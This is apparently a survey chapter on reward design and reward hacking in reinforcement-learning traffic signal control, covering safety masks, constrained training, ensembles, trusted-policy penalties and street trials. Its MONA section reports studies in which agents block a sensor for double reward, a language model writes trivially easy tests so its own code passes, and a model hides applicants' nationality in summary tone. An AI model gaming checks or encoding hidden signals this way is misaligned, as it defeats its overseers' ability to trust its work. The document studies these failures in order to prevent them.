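Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, observed a form of flickering at a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany. The signal would end the east–west green and hold all traffic at red for the required few seconds. If east–west traffic built up in that time, the signal turned green for east–west again without serving north–south. They note that this might earn the most reward but would stress drivers.

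They trained three versions of a PPO controller, with five runs of each. The means below are over all five runs of each version, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Version | Mean reward | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer overrides unsafe choices | −963 | −740 | −1,332 |
| Mask removes unsafe choices | −721 | −686 | −758 |
| Mask also forbids confusing changes | −757 | −747 | −771 |

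The first two versions enforce the same safety rules, so the mask's advantage must come mainly from easier learning. Two of the five runs with the safety layer got stuck on poor policies.

Forbidding signal changes that confuse drivers lowered the mean reward by 5%. Some loss was likely, because removing options cannot raise the best achievable reward and the reward did not penalize confusing drivers. The mask prevents the reversals it forbids, but Müller and Sabatelli do not report how often they occurred without it.

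### GuideLight and the industry's requirements

In *GuideLight*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed a controller around three requirements from the signal industry. It may rely only on traffic flow data, because most cities cannot reliably measure queues or waiting times. It must serve the phases in a fixed order, because most signal hardware supports nothing else. Its cycle must never get shorter as traffic increases.

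The last requirement agrees with the lost-time calculation, since heavier traffic needs longer greens.

Once per cycle, GuideLight can lengthen each green by 5 seconds, shorten it by 5 or leave it unchanged. When the cycle reaches its minimum or maximum length, a mask removes the option that would take it past that limit. Jiang and colleagues tested GuideLight in a simulation of a ten-junction road in Shaoxing, China, against fixed timing and SCATS, a widely used commercial system. They also adapted FRAP, an earlier learned controller, to the same fixed phase order.

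| Controller | Vehicles served | Use of green | Imbalance | Queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 156.0 | 87.6 | −52.6 | −82.8 | 108.1 |
| SCATS | 161.9 | 92.2 | −57.0 | −61.3 | 135.7 |
| FRAP, fixed order | 113.2 | 103.0 | −71.6 | −265.3 | −120.3 |
| GuideLight | 159.6 | 121.8 | −56.0 | −55.7 | 169.7 |

GuideLight had the highest total and a better queue score than SCATS, but served 1.4% fewer vehicles. The total is the sum of the four measures in GuideLight's own reward, and use of green time accounts for 30 points of its 34-point lead.

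That measure can score flickering above stable control. It multiplies the number of vehicles by 2.5 seconds and divides by the length of the green, leaving out the time lost between greens. At the invented junction, 6-second greens with ever-growing queues would score 125%, while the 26-second greens of a stable 60-second cycle would score 115%. A minimum cycle length therefore protects against this weakness in the reward.

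FRAP's result shows that a fixed order does not guarantee good control. Jiang and colleagues also trained GuideLight to imitate simpler controllers, including SCATS, and it performed worse on most measures without the imitation. They found that with reward alone, it did not reliably learn to lengthen the cycle in heavier traffic.

### Short programs that must not penalise the current phase

In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict the control rule itself to a short program. They record a trained network's decisions and have a language model write programs that make similar decisions. Each program scores every phase, and the signal gives green to the phase with the highest score.

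An automatic check compares the scores the program gives a phase on two inputs that differ only in whether that phase is currently green. If the score is lower when the phase is green, the check rejects the program, and the language model has to repair it. Other checks require, for example, that more waiting traffic never lowers a phase's score.

The researchers tested programs based on several teachers, each on seven road networks with five traffic patterns.

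| Teacher | Travel time compared with the teacher | Decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 11.5% shorter | 71% |
| FRAP | 11.8% shorter | 63% |
| MPLight | 0.5% shorter | 73% |
| TinyLight | 8.4% longer | 64% |
| EcoLight, choosing any phase | 22.7% shorter | 48% |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 18.1% longer | 84% |

The averages hide large differences between networks. The program that most often matched its teacher had the worst relative travel time, which Xie and colleagues attribute to accumulated switching errors. Later correct decisions cannot recover the time lost to a mistaken switch.

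The check is too weak to prevent flickering. Max-pressure would pass because it gives a phase the same score whether or not it is green, yet it switches too often at the invented junction. Preventing that would require a bonus for the current phase. One program based on MPLight had such a bonus, and its average travel time at a junction in Hangzhou was 84 seconds, compared with 104 for max-pressure. The program differed in other ways too, so the bonus may explain only part of the gain. Xie and colleagues caution that a program can pass on the sampled inputs and still behave badly in traffic that the check did not cover.

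### Training with a limit on phase changes

Constrained training keeps the reward and adds a separate cost. The aim is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d. Suppose the cost is the number of phase changes per hour and d is 120. The training program subtracts λ from the reward at each change, measures the resulting number of changes C, and then adjusts λ, which is called the multiplier:

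λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. If the signal changes too often, λ rises. If it changes less often than the limit allows, λ falls, but never below zero.

At the invented junction, start with λ at 100 vehicle-seconds per change. The best cycle is then 50 seconds, which means 144 changes an hour. With α = 0.5, the update gives

λ = 100 + 0.5 × (144 − 120) = 112.

The best cycle lengthens to about 52 seconds, with 137 changes an hour, so λ rises again. λ settles at about 147, where the cycle is 60 seconds and the signal changes exactly 120 times an hour. The procedure thus sets the switching penalty, which a designer would otherwise have to guess. If the limit were 200 changes an hour, λ would fall to zero, because the best cycle without a penalty has only 180.

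This example assumes that the controller finds the best timing after every update. In practice, the policy and the multiplier change together, and early estimates of the cost can be badly wrong.

The limit also applies only on average. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the usual formulation bounds the total cost over a whole run, not the cost at each moment. A signal that changes 20 times an hour for half the day and 220 times an hour for the other half averages 120 changes an hour. At 220 changes an hour, it could pass only 1,360 vehicles an hour, so queues would grow if 1,440 arrived.

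### A constrained trial on three city networks

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers with an adjustable multiplier on simulated networks from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. They tested three limits aimed at starvation rather than flickering: how long a light stays green, how many times in a row the controller skips a phase, and how many times in a row it skips a light.

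They compared their method with three others that subtracted a fixed multiple of the same cost from the reward. Averaged over the three networks and three limits, their method's reward was 10 to 13% higher. It served 4.3% more vehicles than IPPO, the strongest competitor on traffic measures, and its average delay was 2.7% lower. In Hangzhou, however, IPPO served more vehicles under every limit. When all three limits applied at once, IPPO served about 2% more vehicles overall but broke the limits more often.

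This comparison comes close to testing an adjustable multiplier against a hand-set penalty, but the new method also learned from stored experience and used an extra network to predict the cost. The multiplier may therefore not explain the whole difference.

The limits on skipping may have led to unnecessary changes. Satheesh and Powell suggest that these limits pushed the controller into poor phases too often, which would explain its smaller gains there. A designer who wants to prevent both starvation and flickering may therefore need a separate limit for each.

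### Slower responses

Critics object that fixed limits stop a controller from responding to sudden changes in traffic. With a 16-second minimum green, a driver who reaches a red light just after the other road turns green waits 20 seconds, even if that road is empty. With a 36-second minimum, the wait is 40 seconds.

Capping how much a green can change has a similar effect. *Traffic Signal Cycle Control with Centralized Critic and Decentralized Actors* (2024) describes an earlier controller that adjusted one phase per cycle by at most 5 seconds, and warns that such designs may struggle when traffic changes quickly. Suppose traffic at the invented junction rises from 1,440 to 1,620 vehicles an hour, and both greens must grow from 16 to 36 seconds. If each can grow by 5 seconds per cycle, this takes about 4 minutes. With the 5% cap that Lee and colleagues used, applied once per cycle, it takes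 about 17 minutes.

A moderate cap may do little harm when traffic is steadier. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, with a fixed order of phases. Their controller chose from nine possible changes to each green.

| Allowed changes (seconds) | Vehicles per hour, busy period | Travel time, quiet period (s) |
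|---|---|---|
| 0, ±1, ±2, ±4, ±8 | 4,417 | 124.4 |
| 0, ±1, ±3, ±9, ±27 | 4,446 | 126.0 |
| 0, ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 | 4,226 | 158.1 |
| 0, ±5, ±10, ±15, ±20 | 4,230 | 145.0 |
| Fixed timing | 4,016 | 129.2 |

Raising the largest change from 8 seconds to 27 made little difference in the first two rows. The first and third rows have the same 8-second cap, but their travel times differ by 34 seconds. Huang and colleagues credit the finer steps near zero. That seems a large effect for using 1-second rather than 2-second steps, so variation between training runs may have contributed. They tested busy and quiet hours separately but did not test the transition between them, when a cap would matter most.

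Some of the lost freedom was never available on real streets, because pedestrians need time to cross.

### Limits also need a specification

Another objection is that a constraint only moves the specification problem, because someone still has to choose what to limit and by how much. In the trial by Satheesh and Powell, for example, the skip counters rise only when the phase changes, so a signal that holds one phase for ever never breaks a skip limit. They also average the cost over every light. On the New York network, with 48 junctions and 12 lights at each, one light that breaks a limit all day therefore adds less than 0.2% to the measured cost.

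The best argument for a fixed limit is that people can understand and check it more easily than a reward weight. A resident can judge whether a maximum red of two minutes is reasonable, and an engineer can verify it from the signal's log. Neither can easily tell whether a switching penalty should be 0.1 or 5. A fixed limit also holds even when the reward is wrong or the network has learned badly.

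But a limit does not remove the incentive behind the behaviour. A reward based on a waiting clock that restarts whenever a vehicle moves could still favour the shortest green allowed. With 1,440 vehicles arriving an hour at the invented junction, a 16-second minimum would keep the queues from growing. With 1,620 arriving, a controller that always chose the minimum would stay within the limit while the queues grew by 180 vehicles an hour.

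## Trials of ensembles and of staying close to a trusted policy

Timing limits leave a bad reward's incentives in place. Designers who cannot write down the true objective can also use an ensemble (several rewards, value estimates or policies in place of one) or penalise the controller for moving too far from a policy that people already trust.

### Several value estimates or several policies

A small error in the estimated returns can reverse a close decision. At the invented two-approach junction, when the green queue has just cleared, changing the signal is better than waiting another step by only about 11 points. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 11 points, a single network makes the wrong choice 24% of the time. Averaging several networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of the number of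 networks.

| Networks averaged | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 1% |

An ensemble of value estimates could therefore reduce the flickering caused by learning errors. The real gain would be smaller, because networks trained on the same traffic tend to share some errors, which averaging does not remove.

Ensembles can also correct a bias in the Q-learning update, which uses the highest of several noisy estimates. The highest estimate is often one with a positive error. With two equally good actions and errors of 11 points, the highest estimate is too high by about 6 points on average. Some methods therefore use the lowest estimate from several networks.

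None of these methods corrects a bad reward. Every network in the ensemble estimates the return from the same reward, so as their errors shrink, the average approaches the true return under that flawed reward. If the reward uses a waiting time that resets whenever a car moves, better estimates would only make the controller choose short greens more consistently.

In an ensemble of policies, several trained controllers vote on each action. If each of five controllers independently makes the wrong choice 24% of the time, the majority is wrong 9% of the time. Voting mainly protects against a training run that went badly, like the two runs that got stuck in Müller and Sabatelli's trial. It gives no protection if the reward favours blocking a ramp, because most of the well-trained controllers will then vote to block it. Averaging continuous outputs can also go wrong, because if one controller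 would steer left around an obstacle and another right, the average of the two is to drive straight into it.

*Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2022) applies ensemble learning to signals and compares several settings of its algorithm, RELight. Experiments that count phase changes with and without an ensemble are hard to find, so the case for using ensembles to remedy flickering rests on calculations like the one above.

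### Several rewards

Only an ensemble of rewards addresses the possibility that the reward is wrong. Suppose a designer is unsure which of three proxy rewards to trust and has four candidate policies for a junction. The invented scores below show the percentage improvement over the city's current plan.

| Policy | Mean speed | Queue | Waiting, restarting clock | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
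| Current plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the main road's green | +30 | −5 | −40 | −5 | −40 |
| Very short greens | −5 | −10 | +45 | +10 | −10 |
| Slightly longer greens | +8 | +6 | +4 | +6 | +4 |

Choosing the policy with the highest average score selects very short greens, because one flawed proxy gives them a huge score. Choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest selects slightly longer greens, the only change that improves all three measures. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains that maximising the average of several rewards is the same as maximising a single reward equal to their mean, so the designer's uncertainty has no effect on the choice.

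The worst-case rule depends on where each scale has its zero. If the designer measures waiting against the best policy instead of the current plan, every entry in the waiting column drops by 45. The worst score for slightly longer greens then falls to −41, while the worst for very short greens stays at −10. The rule now selects very short greens, although the traffic has not changed. The worst case also leaves out pedestrians if all three proxies do.

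### Inferring the other rewards from the one the designer wrote

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not ask the designer to list alternatives. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and they assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

where the reward earned in training comes from the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Two possible true rewards that approve equally of that behaviour stay about equally plausible.

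For example, a designer might choose mean speed as the reward after testing it where two busy roads cross. Mean speed and short journeys favour similar signal timings there, so the designer could have meant either. Where a quiet side street meets a main road, the two goals can favour opposite timings, so a cautious planner would look for a timing that does reasonably well on both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps where a simulated robot crossed dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map contained no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that optimized the reward as written often drove through the lava. One that planned for the worst plausible reward usually avoided it, even when given 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a terrain label. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the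 familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

They also compared reference points for the worst-case rule, and the robot's typical behaviour on the training map worked best. Another option, the starting position, makes the robot stay where it is when the plausible rewards disagree. At a traffic signal, the nearest equivalent might be to hold the current phase, which could deny another road a green light.

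The method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including good things. It also has to solve a planning problem many times and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. These limits make the method hard to apply to a city's traffic signals.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) compromises between the average and the worst case by maximising a weighted sum of the expected return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen fraction of the least favourable rewards. In the table above, if the three proxies are equally likely and the fraction is one third, very short greens would score highest only if the expected return had more than 78% of the weight.

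The method performed better overall than pure worst-case planning and than planning that ignored risk. It needs a probability for each possible reward, though, and calculating these takes a lot of computation for complicated tasks. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions, which controllers for vehicles and insulin pumps need. Pan and colleagues suggest training against a range of rewards to prevent the abrupt failures they found, but did not test this.

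In work on language models, an ensemble is usually a set of reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Coste and colleagues, whose set-up Laidlaw and colleagues reuse for one of their tasks, reported that such ensembles help limit over-optimisation. The models can still make the same errors if they learn from the same human judgements.

### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

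In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if there is any pair of policies for which switching from one to the other raises the first reward and lowers the second. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a designer could use one as a proxy for the other without being misled in this way.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never scores a worse result above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

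Skalse and colleagues proved that if a controller can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, known as its occupancy measure. If neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other. A neural network that adjusts its action probabilities gradually can make such changes.

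The result is less severe if a city allows only a short list of timing plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem for this case and shows that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But the theorem does not show that queue length, or any other convenient measure, is such a proxy.

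The definition is also very strict, because it counts a disagreement between policies that training might never reach. Four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm, though almost all of them would count as hackable under this definition.

### A guarantee relative to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations the base policy meets and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A controller that falls short of the best possible service is therefore not hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy.

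They then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

ΔR and ΔP are the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, averaged per step with discounting. σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is 0 if the two are identical, 1 if the new policy's occupancy measure covers only half of the base policy's in the same proportions, and 4 if it covers only a fifth.

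The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is unrelated to it under the base policy. A controller can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) in proxy reward from the remainder, so any further gain must come from the true reward.

Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. At χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound guarantees a rise in true reward only when χ² is below about 2.8.

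| χ² | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −1.46 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

The bound is cautious. When χ² is 1, the proxy can rise by at most one standard deviation. If it rises that much, the true reward rises by exactly r, which is 0.8 here instead of 0.5.

To use the bound, an engineer must estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward. A city could get these by surveying journey times under its current signals. The bound is also uninformative for a policy that does things the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. A fixed signal plan always changes at the same second, so an engineer would have to add some random variation to it before using it as the base policy.

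Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some tasks the bound can never rise above zero, even though a policy exists that would improve both rewards. Staying close to the base policy can therefore prevent hacking without allowing any improvement.

### Close in actions or close in situations

A simpler way to stay close to the trusted policy is to penalize differences between the actions the two policies would choose in each situation, as developers of language models commonly do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in tasks with many steps, no penalty of this general type can guarantee an improvement, because small differences in action can add up and lead to very different situations.

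Their proof uses a good state, a bad state that the agent can never leave, and a proxy reward that is higher in the bad state. At each step, the base policy moves to the bad state with a probability of 1% and the new policy with 2%. The two policies' actions are nearly the same, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of discounted time rises from a half to two thirds.

The same can happen at a signal. Suppose the base policy gives a car waiting on a side street a 10% chance of a green light at each 5-second decision, so the average wait is 50 seconds. If the new policy lowers that chance to 2%, the action probabilities differ by only 8 percentage points, but the average wait rises to 250 seconds. Comparing occupancy measures would show how much more often the junction has a car waiting.

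Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly for a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate how they differ. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. Its output is used to estimate the ratio of how often the two policies produce each combination of situation and action. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy produces a combination more often than the base policy, update the policy with PPO, and repeat.

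The chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more than does the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for language models. If the base policy stops on a ramp in 0.1% of steps and the new policy stops there in 50%, the χ² divergence is about 249 and the KL divergence is about 2.8.

### Results for merging, epidemics and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several weights for each penalty, with five training runs per weight. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight for chi-squared penalties, and values closer to zero are better. For insulin, the proxy is cost and the true reward is health.

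| Policy | Merge (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Kept close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Kept close in states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| Kept close in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Keeping the policy close to the trusted policy in both states and actions prevented hacking in all three tasks. In the merge and insulin tasks, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, even the better of the two state-based penalties achieved only 16%, perhaps because the best strategies there differ greatly from what governments had done.

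The merge results give little support to the argument for comparing situations instead of actions, since keeping the actions close worked almost as well and comparing states alone was worse. The argument's support comes from the epidemic and insulin tasks, where keeping the actions close did not improve on the base policy. The choice of divergence mattered less, since KL penalties on states and actions scored −1.25 thousand on the merge and −48.9 thousand on insulin.

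The weight of the penalty had a large effect. These are the merge results for a chi-squared penalty on states and actions.

| Penalty weight | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

At a penalty weight of 0.00002, the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30 thousand, so at least one run must have hacked the reward. A quarter of the best weight led to failure, while five times the best weight still beat the base policy, so a designer who is unsure should start with a strong penalty.

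The researchers chose the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer often cannot measure. Their theorem suggests a weight of σ_P√(1 − r²). With their estimate of 0.0002 for σ_P, a correlation r of 0.8 would give 0.00012, close to a tested weight that worked well. So a rough estimate of the correlation might have been enough to choose a good weight in this task.

None of these tasks involved a traffic signal, and the researchers did not measure switching. In principle, penalizing departures from the base policy's states and actions should discourage flickering if that policy seldom changes phase, because each extra change would be an unusual action. The penalty would also tend to preserve the base policy's faults. If the existing plan gives pedestrians too little time, a controller trained to stay close to it probably will too.

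### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

A trusted policy can also help engineers check a controller after training. Pan and colleagues took policies from networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labeled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. A detector then had to identify the problematic policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network.

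At regular intervals in a simulated run, the detector measured the distance between the action probabilities of the two policies. It took either the mean of these distances or their range. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances in the table are standard ways to compare probability distributions. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

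| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

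The scores range from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. For the cars that stop on the ramp, the two detectors based on means did little better than guessing. An engineer would not know in advance which detector to use, so the best score in each row overstates what one could expect in practice.

The samples were also small. The first row is based on seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, or 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would add almost 5 percentage points. Leaving out ambiguous policies probably made the task easier.

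These detectors compare actions, so they can miss a small difference that leads to very different traffic, or flag a large difference that does no harm. An engineer can detect flickering without them by checking the signal's log for how often the phase changes. General detectors would be more useful for failures that nobody has thought to look for.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Most proposals for better signal control make the learner look further ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead makes it look less far ahead to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high return from a series of actions that would not have earned it separately. For example, one action might disable a sensor so that a later one earns undeserved reward.

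MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + approval

and ignores all later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still make long-term plans, but only to the extent that the overseer recognises their value in advance.

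The researchers tested the idea in a small grid where a robot should push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A robot that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. With accurate approval, the myopic learner pushed in one box as intended, while learners with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the robot needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it still did so without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

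In another test, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its program could pass easily. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

These results are consistent with the finding that short horizons cause starvation at a signal, because MONA replaces the learner's own foresight with the overseer's. Without the overseer's approval, the learner would never change the signal at the invented junction. Even after the green queue has cleared, changing the signal leaves half a vehicle more in the queues 5 seconds later than keeping it does.

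Suppose an engineer gives the controller 1 point of approval for changing the signal after the green queue has cleared. The approval outweighs the half-point loss, so the controller changes the signal. While a queue remains at the green light, a change earns no approval, so the controller holds the phase. This produces the stable 40-second cycle that a far-sighted learner would find, but the engineer had to know beforehand that it was a good plan.

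The approval cannot be potential-based shaping. With a discount factor of 0, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and so cannot affect the choice of action. The approval has to change which action is best, so a mistaken overseer can make the controller worse.

The source of the approval also matters. In one task, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. When the researchers based the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. An engineer who set the approval for a traffic signal controller by running a simulation and recording the later reward would likewise bring back any flaw in that reward.

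Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may prevent a learner from finding good strategies that the overseer does not understand, and in 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. The restarting waiting clock allows this kind of hacking, because one brief green light earns the reward at once.

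## Street trials, other deployments and surveys of published rewards

Learned controllers have run real traffic lights since at least 2020, usually at one or a few junctions. Accounts of these trials report how much faster traffic moved but not how often the lights changed, so they are weak evidence about flickering. Deployments on highways and in cooling plants show more about what engineers do when a reward alone does not produce the behaviour they want.

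### Traffic lights in Lemgo, Greater Manchester and Cambridge

A research team in the German town of Lemgo planned to have a learned controller run ten sets of traffic lights along one street. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) explains that upgrading the junctions took so much work that the team completed only one. The 30-month project ended in August 2022, with travel times about 10% shorter on average. The closing statement omits which controller was used for comparison and how long the learned one ran the lights. Its other figures, 15 to 20% less noise and pollution and up to 20% fewer stops, come from simulation.

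*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's simulator, which includes a logic unit that makes the signal obey safety and legal rules. Müller also led the street project, but its closing statement does not mention whether real drivers encountered the confusing reversals that Müller and Sabatelli observed in simulation.

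A controller trained by reinforcement learning ran three neighbouring junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020, and by 2021 a single controller was making the decisions for five. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an account in Highways News by the system's developer, VivaCity, also reports that the system was then running one junction from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring. Early results showed journeys 30% shorter on "key routes". That measure could leave out side streets, so a controller could improve it partly by making drivers on those streets wait. VivaCity also gives a figure of 23% for journeys through a junction.

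According to Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, the Lemgo team was the first to test deep reinforcement learning on real traffic lights. The earlier Manchester trial casts doubt on this claim, which holds only if the Manchester controller did not use a deep network.

The same company's system then went on trial in Cambridge. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) describes a 12-month pilot at a junction run by MOVA, the commercial system that Koohy and colleagues used as a baseline, and in an area run by SCOOT, which coordinates several junctions. VivaCity says an outside evaluator compared the learned controller with a recently validated version of MOVA. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the two managed congestion about equally well.

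| Trial | Junctions | Compared with | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester, from 2020 | 3, then 5, later 15 in all | Existing control | Journeys 23% shorter at one junction |
| Lemgo, to 2022 | 1 | Not stated | Journeys about 10% shorter |
| Cambridge, 2020–22 | One junction and one corridor | Several systems, including recalibrated MOVA | Journeys 1% shorter; pedestrian waits 30% shorter when given priority |

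The quality of the existing control may explain much of the difference between Manchester and Cambridge. The developer says SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30% over time unless engineers recalibrate it. Recalibration alone could therefore have achieved most of a 23% gain over a neglected system. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the sites and the systems also differed.

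VivaCity reports shorter waits for pedestrians in Cambridge, and a weak baseline for cars is less likely to explain that result. The shorter waits also show how much the choice of objective matters, since most published rewards for traffic signals give pedestrians no weight.

After the Cambridge trial, the company added an option to serve the phases in a fixed or a variable order. It does not say why. A fixed order makes a signal more predictable for drivers but does not by itself stop the signal from changing too often.

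### What timing rules hide

Real signals have minimum greens and clearance times, which make flickering hard to see. If the minimum green is 16 seconds, a controller that changes the lights at every opportunity would produce a steady series of 16-second greens, much like an ordinary fixed plan.

An engineer could detect this from the signal's log by counting how many greens end as soon as they are allowed to while a queue is still discharging. If most greens in heavy traffic end this way, the minimum green, rather than the controller, is probably setting their length. None of the accounts of the three trials reports this count, or the number of phase changes with and without the learned controller.

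Meeß, Gerner and colleagues (2024), in *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning*, call real-world use "still a challenge". Earlier trials had shown that it was possible, but their small scale supports that description. Meeß and colleagues propose that the learner adjust the settings of a control programme written by traffic engineers, which improved traffic flow by more than 20% in simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the Lemgo institute, has since moved on to several connected junctions in *Project KISLEK*.

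A more recent street trial began in August 2025, when a new controller took over the busiest junction in Marin County, California. It simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowed plans. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time spent at the junction. The department does not describe the controller as a reinforcement learner, so the result provides little evidence about learned rewards.

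### Speed limits on a Tennessee highway

The best-documented deployment sets speed limits instead of traffic lights. Since March 2024, 67 learned controllers have chosen the limits on overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025).

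The reward has three terms. One penalises a high limit in congested traffic, one favours limits that step down smoothly before a queue, and one favours high limits when the road is clear. These terms did not guarantee everything that the highway's operators required, so the engineers added a mask and three rules:

- The mask stops the limit from falling by more than 10 miles per hour between one sign and the next.
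- A speed-matching rule replaces some choices of 30 or 70 with a limit closer to the speed of traffic.
- A cap enforces lower maximum limits on some stretches.
- A "debounce" rule prevents a sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

The debounce rule addresses flickering that drivers see from one sign to the next along the road, not how often a single sign changes. The controllers also receive sensor readings averaged over 90 seconds, which probably makes their choices steadier. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each sign changed.

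They do report how often the rules overrode the network. The table covers the signs with a normal maximum of 70.

| Direction and time | Network's choice stood | Speed matching | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|
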